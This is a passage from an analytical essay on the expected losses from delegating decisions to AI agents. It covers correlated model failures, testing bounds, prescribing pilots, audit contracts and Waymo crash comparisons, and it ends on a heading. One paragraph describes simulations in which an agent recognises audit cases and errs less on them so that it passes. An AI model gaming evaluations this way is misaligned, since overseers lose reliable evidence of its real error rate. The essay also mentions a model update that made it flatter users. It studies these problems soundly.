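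Delay can cause irreversible losses too. If an agent detects a fraudulent transfer but has to wait for permission to stop it, the money may be gone before anyone responds. Requiring approval for every irreversible action can increase losses where speed matters, unless the company treats stopping or pausing a transaction differently from completing one.

Delegation can also become hard to reverse. Shu and Wei describe how organisations reduce staff, redesign their tools around AI output and stop maintaining their procedures for unusual cases. A company may start with a trial that it could end in a day, but find two years later that nobody can take the work back. To prevent this, it has to keep paying and training people to do the work, and it should count that cost when it decides whether to delegate.

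## One model making the same error in many places

When many companies delegate decisions to the same AI model, a single flaw can cause the same error at all of them at once. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause makes several components fail together.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, no agent fails on about 37% of days, five or more fail on about 0.4% of days, and ten or more almost never do. If they all fail together, no agent fails on 99.9% of days, and all 1,000 fail on the other 0.1%. Both cases average one failure a day, so if every failure costs $1,000, the expected loss is $1,000 a day in both.

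Dependence alone therefore doesn't change the expected loss. A company that runs one of these agents couldn't detect the dependence from its own records, because its agent fails about once in 1,000 days either way.

### When simultaneous failures cost more

Let C(k) be the total cost of k failures on the same day, n the number of agents and q the chance that each one fails. If a few failures on the same day cost no more each than one alone, then

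expected loss when agents fail independently ≈ n × q × C(1)

expected loss when agents fail together = q × C(n)

The second is larger only if C(n) is greater than n × C(1), meaning that n simultaneous failures cause a greater total loss than n separate ones.

Suppose each failed agent costs its owner $1,000 a day until a repair crew restores it, and the crew can restore ten agents a day. Independent failures almost never exceed that capacity, so each costs $1,000. If all 1,000 agents fail at once, the crew needs 100 days, and the average agent is down for 50.5 days, for a total cost of $50.5 million. The table ignores the chance of a second mass failure during repairs.

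| How the agents fail | Average failures a day | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | $1,000 |
| A tenth of failures from a shared cause | 1 | $5,950 |
| All together | 1 | $50,500 |
| All together, but a tenth as often | 0.1 | $5,050 |

If companies replaced 1,000 independent agents with copies of one model that failed a tenth as often, their expected loss would still rise fivefold. The shared model would have to fail about a fiftieth as often as the independent agents to keep the expected loss at $1,000.

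A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 similarly overloaded the human backup for Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed the company's inability to help so many cars at once.

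One taxi waiting for an answer causes little harm, but some of these taxis blocked one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, clearing such gridlock may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. The harm from a mass stoppage also depends on when it happens. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns about hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

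Insurance can fail under simultaneous losses too. Trout and colleagues cite the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a precedent. They put the total economic loss at about $150 billion in today's money, of which lives and property account for $56 billion. Consumers' fear explains most of the rest, but insurers also stopped covering terrorism. Airlines and builders then could not meet the insurance terms of their loans, which grounded flights and halted major construction projects. A large AI accident could likewise lead insurers to stop covering companies that had suffered no error.

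### The average of the worst cases

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of periods. Unlike the ordinary average, it rises when failures tend to happen together. On the worst 0.1% of days, an average of about six of the 1,000 agents fail if their failures are independent, while all 1,000 fail if they fail together.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents does not remove this risk if they share a model. In their theorem, each agent's loss has two parts, one from its own independent errors and one from a shock that hits every agent. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

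M × p_shock / w + μ

Here M is the loss the shock causes each agent, p_shock is the probability of the shock, w is the share of cases counted as the worst, and μ is the average loss from an agent's own errors. The formula applies when p_shock is no greater than w. The ordinary expected loss is M × p_shock + μ, which is always smaller.

In their illustration, M is 1, the shock has a 3% chance, w is 5% and μ is 0.15. The expected loss is 0.18 per agent. The shock accounts for three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Their simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the expected shortfall fell towards the ordinary average as they added agents, because the independent errors balanced out.

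The theorem concerns how bad the worst periods are, which matters for reserves and insurance. It does not imply a higher expected loss, and its parameters are illustrative. Under its formula, dividing the agents equally among three models with independent shocks of the same size and probability would reduce the expected shortfall from 0.75 to about 0.50 and leave the expected loss at 0.18.

### Three providers

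The market for AI models is about that concentrated. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies also supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents depend on.

Their precedent for a failure at such a supplier is the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security software update caused American losses they put at tens of billions of dollars. They expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI failures on that scale, but for now insurers often exclude large outages at model providers and cap policies at tens of millions of dollars.

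The 80% figure overstates how many agents would fail together. Each provider offers several families of models with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup works well against an outage, which developers easily notice, but it is less useful when a model gives a plausible wrong answer, because nothing prompts them to switch.

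#### Different models, similar errors

Switching to another provider's model may not change the answer, either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them.

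Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. When older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimated the probabilities of 568 events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Part of this correlation comes from surprising events, which make all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model specialised for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors, and errors remained correlated when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier model.

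*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how much of this agreement is excessive can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions. For example, if one wrong answer is especially plausible, even unrelated models will choose it more often than they would by chance.

Shared errors raise the expected loss when one model checks another. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of decisions and a checker catches 90% of those errors, so that 0.1% of decisions cause harm. If the checker instead misses a third of the errors because it has the same weakness as the agent, and catches 90% of the rest, 0.4% of decisions cause harm, four times as many.

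A person may be a more independent checker than another model. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to identify AI-generated images of legal evidence. The correlation in which images they judged correctly was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Even an independent checker has to pay attention, however, and human testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's August study.

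### Errors that trigger further errors

One error can also cause the next. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) call AI risk "turbulent" when incidents make later ones more likely. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong location. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already seen code containing that step.

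They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model that researchers also use for clusters of cyberattacks. In simplified form, the rate of incidents at time t is

rate(t) = baseline + sum of the effects of past incidents

Each incident raises the rate of further incidents, and this effect fades with time. The full model has two kinds of incident, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and either kind can trigger the other.

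If each error triggers an average of b further errors, and b is below 1, the total number of errors per original error is

1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b)

The total is two if b is 0.5 and four if b is 0.75. Suppose a better agent makes half as many original errors, but its owner lets it work longer before anyone reviews its work, so b rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The total number of errors stays the same.

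#### What the data support

Yan and colleagues tested whether knowing about past incidents improves predictions of new ones. They fitted their model to coding sessions from five software projects and tested it on 78 other sessions containing 52 incidents. They also analysed 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents pursue goals under constraints. Those runs included 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. On both datasets, the model with incident history predicted new incidents better than a matched model without it, and the 90% confidence intervals excluded zero improvement.

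These results are stronger evidence that errors cluster than that one error triggers another. An unusually difficult session could produce several errors even if none caused another, and the matched models may not account for every difference in difficulty. Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory and the incident labels provisional.

The loss model assumes that the severity of each incident follows the same distribution regardless of earlier incidents, so expected loss rises during a cluster only because incidents become more frequent. This assumption could understate the loss if later errors build on earlier ones and are harder to repair, as when an agent trains staff or other software on a false record.

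In their simulations, a human supervisor who sees the incident history decides when to take control from the AI. When the AI starts in control, the best policy they found puts the human in control for 0.9% of the working time if incidents trigger few others, and 74% if triggering is three times as strong. The benefit of supervision is assumed in these simulations, so the percentages are not estimates for real projects.

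#### Errors that spread between agents

An error can also pass from one agent to another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of contagion, each affected agent passes the problem to an average of β others. Below a β of 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a share S of all agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

A large outbreak reaches 31% of agents if β is 1.2 and 80% if β is 2. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak with one starting point to 20% of all agents.

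Using different models can lower β if an error that misleads one model doesn't mislead another. But Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with entirely different models can still have bad periods together if they rely on one another more under stress. In their illustration of this, the expected shortfall is 0.29 and the average loss is 0.17. Nobody has established that agents behave this way, and Nagaraj and Lee propose experiments to find out.

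Experiments have had mixed results on whether errors spread between agents. Yan and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues, who found that one planted error could cause widespread failure and a persistent false consensus among cooperating agents. They also cite Jamshidi and colleagues, who found that false statements faded as they passed between agents, although some true information disappeared too.

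### Correcting every copy at once

One advantage of a shared model is that its provider can correct every copy at once. In the repair example, a software update that restored all 1,000 agents in half a day would reduce the cost of a mass failure from $50.5 million to $500,000. The expected daily loss would then be $500, half as much as with independent failures.

Users of a shared model can also discover its flaws sooner. Suppose 1,000 companies each delegate 100 decisions a day, and a flaw affects one decision in 10,000. If they share a model, they will see about ten errors on the first day. If one company reports the flaw and the provider fixes it that night, those ten are the only errors. If each company has a separate model with a similar flaw, each will discover its flaw only after at least one error, for a total of at least 1,000 errors.

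Corrections can be quick in practice. Three days after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said it would strengthen its software, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Trout and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, then reversed it about a week later. They add that developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so flaws have less time to cause losses.

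An error can be corrected quickly only if somebody notices it, and correcting it cannot undo irreversible damage. Updates can also introduce faults, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. If an update went to 1% of the 1,000 agents first, a fault that appeared immediately would affect only ten, which the repair crew could restore in a day for $10,000. But a staged release would not catch a flaw that appears only when an unusual event, such as a citywide power cut, affects every agent.

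#### Shared errors among people

Human errors aren't independent either. Clerks who learn from the same manual repeat its mistakes, and a badly designed bonus can push a whole sales team towards the same bad decision. Spiro gives the example of financial institutions that use the same risk models and so suffer losses together.

Human forecasters' errors are also correlated, typically at 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research that Spiro cites, but that is well below the 0.77 for AI models. AI may have learned some of its shared errors from people. The biases of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release closely resembled those of the AI models across five subject areas, though five are too few to establish the pattern.

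The loss added by sharing a model therefore depends on how often people would have failed together. If clerks in the repair example made errors as often as the agents, and a tenth of those errors had a shared cause, their expected daily loss would be $5,950. Replacing them with a single model that failed equally often, but always everywhere at once, would multiply that loss by about 8.5 instead of 50.

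## How much testing a given level of stakes requires

A company that wants to keep its expected loss per decision below a budget B needs p × S to be less than B. The error rate therefore has to satisfy

p < B / S

If a company accepts an expected loss of $1 per decision, an agent whose errors cost $1,000 on average may err at most once in 1,000 decisions. If its errors cost $1 million, it may err at most once in a million. The company also needs evidence that the agent meets this requirement, and the amount it needs grows in proportion to the stakes.

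### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes n independent test decisions without a harmful error. If its error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Setting 3/n equal to B/S gives the number of error-free trials the company needs:

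n = 3S / B

| Average cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate, B = $1 | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in a million | 3 million |

The approximation is close. Srivastava gives the exact numbers for error rates of 1% and 0.1% as 299 and 2,995.

An agent that only just meets the requirement will usually fail the test. If its true error rate is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 3S/B trials without an error, and at a tenth of the limit it has a 74% chance. A company can decide in advance to tolerate one error, but it then needs about 4.7S/B trials. The company also has to know S, and when losses are heavy-tailed, the average of past losses is usually lower than the true average.

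High-stakes decisions are also usually rarer. A retailer that issues a million refunds a year issues 300 in less than three hours. If it makes 10,000 large payments a year, it takes 300 years to make 3 million. If the sizes of decisions follow a power law with a tail index of 0.5, decisions with 100 times as much at stake are ten times rarer. The company needs 100 times as many of them, so collecting the evidence takes 1,000 times as long.

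Testing on real payments is also expensive. An agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit would make three errors on average in 3S/B trials. Those errors would cost 3S in total, or $3 million if each one costs $1 million.

### Classic results on the limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

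Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement hardly reduces the testing required. For one program with a known history of faults, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what error-free operation should lead an observer to expect. For somebody with no other information, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has the following chance of running for another t hours:

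t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, it must first run a billion hours without failing, unless there are strong independent reasons to trust the design. Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold, because the most troublesome faults had appeared early.

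*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

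These calculations concern what a developer can show before release. A commercial fleet of 5,000 such cars would drive 275 million miles in three months, but its passengers and other road users would bear the risk in the meantime.

### When the record stops counting

The rule of three assumes that the agent and its work stay the same. If a provider replaces the model, the old record describes a different system. The highest average severity that a record of n error-free decisions can support is

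S = n × B / 3

Suppose a company makes 100,000 payments a month and its provider updates the model every three months. If the company has to restart its count after each update, it never has more than 300,000 relevant payments. At a budget of $1, that is enough to support an average severity of $100,000. A company that makes 10,000 payments a year would collect only 2,500 between updates, enough to support an average severity of about $830.

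An update that corrects one error can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that testing can give confidence in a fix only if the system runs for a long time afterwards.

Discarding all the evidence after each change would often be too strict. Srivastava proposes that companies record which components each test result depends on. A major change to a critical component would invalidate the result, a minor one would require a new test, and a patch only a review. For example, if software outside the model blocks refunds above a limit, evidence that the block works could still be valid after the model changes. Srivastava has not tested these rules in practice, and they don't account for many small patches that add up to a large change.

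A change in the work can be harder to notice. Suppose the company has made 300,000 domestic payments without an error, then starts paying foreign suppliers, and these payments make up 1% of the total. If the agent gets one in ten of them wrong, its overall error rate is one in 1,000, which is 100 times the bound that the record seemed to support.

### Targets graded by severity

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on failures with worse consequences. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The B/S requirement also sets a different target for each level of stakes.

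*New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about their benchmark study, suggests that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need three to five "nines" of accuracy, or 99.9% to 99.999%. If every failure were harmful, an expected-loss budget of $1 per decision would allow an average severity of $1,000 at three nines and $100,000 at five, while an average severity of $1 million would require six. The post's figure counts all failures, including harmless ones, so requiring a given number of nines for accuracy is stricter than requiring the same number for avoiding harmful errors.

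They expected each additional nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last, and doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach the range they suggested. If harmful errors halve every ten months, as incidents per unit of AI use did from 2023 to 2025, each nine takes about 2.8 years.

Graded targets let a company concentrate its testing on the decisions that need it, but they don't reduce the evidence required for those decisions. Showing 99.999% reliability still takes 300,000 trials without a failure. The company also has to recognise a decision's stakes beforehand.

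### Simulated rare events

A simulator can produce cases faster than they occur in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet their aviation standard. They set this result aside because flight computers process at least ten inputs a second. Many AI agents are more like the slower system because they make few large decisions, and a company can test many copies at once. At ten cents per simulated payment, 3 million trials would cost $300,000.

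Testing can also focus on difficult cases. Suppose 0.1% of payments are unusual. To keep their contribution to the overall error rate below one in a million, the agent has to err on fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Showing this takes 3,000 error-free simulations of unusual payments. Routine payments need separate evidence, but examples of them are easier to find.

The calculation fails if the simulated cases differ from the real ones. Three million variations on 1,000 old invoices are not 3 million independent trials, and a simulator based on past problems may leave out a new supplier's format. Someone also has to determine the correct answer for each case. Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the test.

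### Safeguards that fail together

Combining safeguards appears to reduce the testing needed. Suppose an agent errs on one decision in 1,000 and a separate check misses one error in 1,000. If the misses are independent of the agent's errors, one decision in a million causes harm. A company could then test each part about 3,000 times instead of the whole system 3 million times.

If the safeguards don't fail independently, their combined failure rate could be anywhere from zero to one in 1,000. Srivastava recommends assuming the worst case, one in 1,000, unless a company has shown that the failures are independent.

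Showing that is difficult because the company needs to know how often the check misses the agent's own errors, and collecting 3,000 of the agent's errors would take 3 million decisions. The company can plant errors instead, but then it has to assume that the check catches planted and natural errors equally often. Butler and Finelli found the same circularity in aircraft software. In their example, two versions of a program fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see both fail at once.

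Experiments with less reliable software have found that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe a study by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, and different versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs tend to fail on the same ones. Using several versions still improved reliability in experiments, but by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

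### Raising the stakes in stages

A company can start with small decisions and raise the stakes as the record grows. Under the rule of three, it could allow an average severity of nB/3 after n error-free decisions. If the budget B is $1, 3,000 error-free decisions would allow an average severity of $1,000, and $1 million would still require 3 million.

Testing in stages therefore makes errors during the trial cheaper, but it does not reduce the evidence required. An agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 makes its first error after about 1,000 decisions on average. Under this rule, that error would cost about $333, compared with $1 million if the company had started with its largest payments.

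The evidence carries over only if success on small decisions predicts success on large ones. An agent that handles $500 invoices perfectly may never have encountered the special terms of a $1 million contract. The company therefore needs a new test when the kind of decision changes along with the amount.

#### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits how severe its errors can be.

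If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%. After 500 cases with no errors, it would be 0.6%, which still allows up to 300 errors among 50,000 patients. The table shows the probability of finding no errors at different true error rates.

| True error rate | No errors in 100 cases | No errors in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
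| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The reviews would almost certainly reveal a common mistake, such as regularly choosing the wrong strength of cream, but would probably miss one that harmed one patient in 10,000. If the budget for expected losses were $5 per prescription, close to the service's lowest monthly price, 500 clean cases would be enough only if the average error caused no more than about $830 in harm. That limit may be reasonable for skin irritation, but not for a drug that could cause permanent injury.

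These bounds assume that physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound after 500 cases doubles to 1.2%. The weekly samples would add evidence slowly. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and found no errors for a year, the bound would fall from 0.6% to about 0.2%.

The state's permission is also limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company expires 12 months after launch unless the parties extend it, and it includes a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement.

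An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's AI system renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10% of later ones. If they find no errors in the first 250, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Counting each class separately keeps a good record with one kind of drug from hiding errors with another, but the threshold is the same for every class, however dangerous a mistake would be. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

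### Error budgets in delegation contracts

A company that tests its own agent may have reasons to make the results look good. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a "delegation contract" to address this. The contract fixes the agent's configuration and states the highest acceptable failure rate for a declared mix of cases. It also includes an expiry date and a rule for returning the work to a fallback, such as a person, if monitoring detects a problem.

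The "error budget" in these contracts is the allowed chance of approving an unacceptable agent, not the number of mistakes an agent may make. Repeated testing can push the chance of a wrong approval above that limit. If an unacceptable agent has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 71% chance of passing at least one of 24 tests.

deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of testing, in which some agents were acceptable and others had failure rates exactly at the limit. Giving every round a new 5% budget approved 94% of the acceptable agents, but 23% of the simulations included at least one wrong approval. Halving the budget each round cut that figure to 1% but approved only 21% of the acceptable agents. Another method, which restores part of the budget after each approval, approved 92% of them. About 3% of its approvals were wrong, although 34% of the simulations included at least one. A regulator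 therefore has to choose between preventing any wrong approval and limiting the share of approvals that are wrong.

Other simulations tested how a company might mislead an auditor. The failure limit was 5%, the test had 400 cases, and the agent normally failed 6% of the time. If the agent recognised every test case and made 60% fewer errors on them, it passed the test 74% of the time. When the auditor secretly selected real cases in advance, the agent passed 0.2% of the time. Test cases that are tidier than real ones can distort the results in the same way, even if the company is honest.

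An average failure rate can also hide frequent failures in a small group of cases. An agent that failed on 15% of a group making up 1% of its work, and on 2% of everything else, still passed the 400-case test 85% of the time. Testing that group reliably would require about 31,200 cases in total. If the group contained the highest-stakes decisions, the 400-case test would provide almost no information about most of the expected loss.

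deVadoss pairs each way of evading the contract with a countermeasure, but every countermeasure leaves a gap.

| Evasion | Countermeasure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an easier mix of cases | Charge a penalty based on the cases that actually arrive | Somebody has to observe those cases, and the penalty limits the deception without eliminating it |
| Perform better on recognised tests | Secretly select real cases for audit | Somebody has to judge the results later without alerting the system |
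| Split one deployment into several to get new budgets | Give the whole firm one budget | The enforcer has to know which firm runs each deployment |
| Define groups so that averages hide failures | Fix the groups in advance and sample each one | Small groups require very large audits |
| Report only the number of incidents | Include the cost of the fallback | The company has to disclose that cost, or somebody has to estimate it |
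| Change the configuration quietly | Let the platform check a digital fingerprint of it | The check cannot detect assumptions that nobody recorded |

A company that controls who judges the audited cases can still corrupt the process. deVadoss has no technical solution and calls for independent judges. He proposes that app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers require the contracts as a condition of service, but does not say who would supervise them.

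All the results come from simulations that didn't involve a real AI system. The simulations also counted every failure as equally harmful, so a company would need a separate limit of B/S for each level of severity. Showing that the failure rate is below a limit of one in a million, at the paper's 97.5% confidence level, would take about 3.7 million cases even if none failed. The contract can make a company's evidence more trustworthy, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence a high-stakes agent needs.

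## Comparison with human error and with the gains from delegation

If a company doesn't delegate a decision to an AI, a person usually has to make it, and people make mistakes too. The strongest objection to the argument is based on this fact.

Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 supplier payments a year, each of $1 million, and get one in 1,000 wrong, losing the full amount each time. Their expected loss is $10 million a year. An agent that errs on one payment in 10,000 would have an expected loss of $1 million. If the payments grow to $10 million each, the expected losses rise to $100 million for the staff and $10 million for the agent. Delegation then reduces the expected loss by $90 million a year instead of $9 million, so higher stakes strengthen the case for it.

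When an error costs the same whoever makes it, delegating a decision changes the expected loss by

(p_AI − p_human) × S

When an AI makes a decision that a person would otherwise have made, the two error rates alone determine whether expected loss rises or falls. If the AI errs less often, delegation lowers expected loss however high the stakes. A rise in losses from AI errors may then mean only that AI systems are making decisions people used to make.

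### Incremental loss

*Incremental loss* is the expected loss with the AI minus the expected loss under the arrangement it replaces. Srivastava requires companies to specify that arrangement and notes that incremental loss can be negative. He also warns that attributing the difference to the AI takes a study designed to show cause and effect.

A hypothetical company makes 90,000 small decisions a year, with $100 at stake in each, and 10,000 large ones, with $10,000 at stake in each. Its staff make errors in 1% of each kind. In the first year, it delegates the small decisions to an AI system with an error rate of 0.5%. In the second year, the system's error rate falls to 0.2% and the company delegates the large decisions too.

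| | Loss from AI errors | Loss from human errors | Total loss | Incremental loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $0 | $1,090,000 | $1,090,000 | – |
| First year | $45,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,045,000 | −$45,000 |
| Second year | $218,000 | $0 | $218,000 | −$872,000 |

The AI's errors become 60% rarer between the first year and the second, but the loss they cause rises nearly fivefold. Expected loss per delegated decision also rises, from $0.50 to $2.18. The growth condition therefore holds, but the company still loses 80% less than it did before it used AI.

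Trout and colleagues' index has the same limitation, because it counts AI incidents but not the mistakes people would have made doing the same work. Total losses could be rising or falling while AI incidents double each year.

### When the argument survives

The objection depends on three assumptions, any of which can be false: that the AI errs less often than people on the decisions in question, that someone would have made those decisions anyway, and that the AI's errors cause no larger losses than human errors.

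An AI system can be better than its predecessor, and better than people on average, but worse than people at the decisions newly delegated to it. Suppose that in the second year of the example, the AI errs on 0.2% of small decisions but 1.5% of large ones. Its average error rate is 0.33%, down from 0.5% the year before and a third of the human rate. But its errors on large decisions cost $1.5 million, bringing the total loss to about $1.52 million, which is $428,000 more than before the company used AI. Delegating only the small decisions would reduce the total loss to $1,018,000.

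When an AI makes a decision that nobody would otherwise have made, it avoids no human error, so all of its expected loss is additional. For example, an agent might enter 1,000 negotiations that the company's staff had no time for and make a $50,000 mistake in 0.2% of them. That adds $100,000 to the company's expected loss, even if human negotiators would have erred five times as often. The new deals may be worth far more than $100,000, but that gain would then be the reason to delegate, rather than any reduction in errors.

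AI errors can also cost more because the system works faster, repeats a mistake or goes unchecked for longer. A clerk who enters the wrong exchange rate might notice after three invoices, while an agent might process 400 before a daily check. If each wrong invoice costs $50 and the clerk makes this mistake 20 times a year, the yearly loss is $3,000. If the agent makes it twice a year, the yearly loss is $40,000. Copies of the same model may repeat the mistake at other companies. But 400 identical errors may be easier to find and reverse than 400 different ones.

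### Evidence from driverless cars

Driving provides some of the best evidence for the objection, because people would have driven many of the same trips and police record human crashes.

Waymo compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It counted its own crashes from federally required reports and took the human crash rate from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It adjusted the human rate for where its cars drive most within each city and for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

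Those rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo's cars and about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. A list of AI incidents would include the 182 crashes but not the 841 that Waymo estimates its cars avoided.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a similar reduction in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and judged which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. It had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute warned that federal crash reporting isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other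 companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The choice of human baseline affects these comparisons. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the car seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

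A city could also compare robotaxis with other uses of its money and attention. Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if robotaxis prove safer.

#### Deaths

Waymo's mileage provides much less evidence about deaths. Americans had 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to about three deaths. The national rate is only a rough benchmark for Waymo, because it includes freeways and rural roads.

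If Waymo's cars were as deadly as that average, they would have about a 5% chance of no deaths over the whole distance and about a 20% chance of at most one. If they were 82% less deadly, they would still have about a 42% chance of at least one death. A single death would be weak evidence either way. Waymo has driven only about 3% of the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to measure a death rate precisely.

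Waymo says it has too few miles to report deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes in this combined category, or about three instead of 58. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether their death rate is lower. If all three crashes had been fatal, the death rate would have matched the national one, and the reduction in the combined category would still have been 95%.

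Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). With so few expected deaths, one or two such crashes could change the comparison even if the AI made no mistake.

#### New trips

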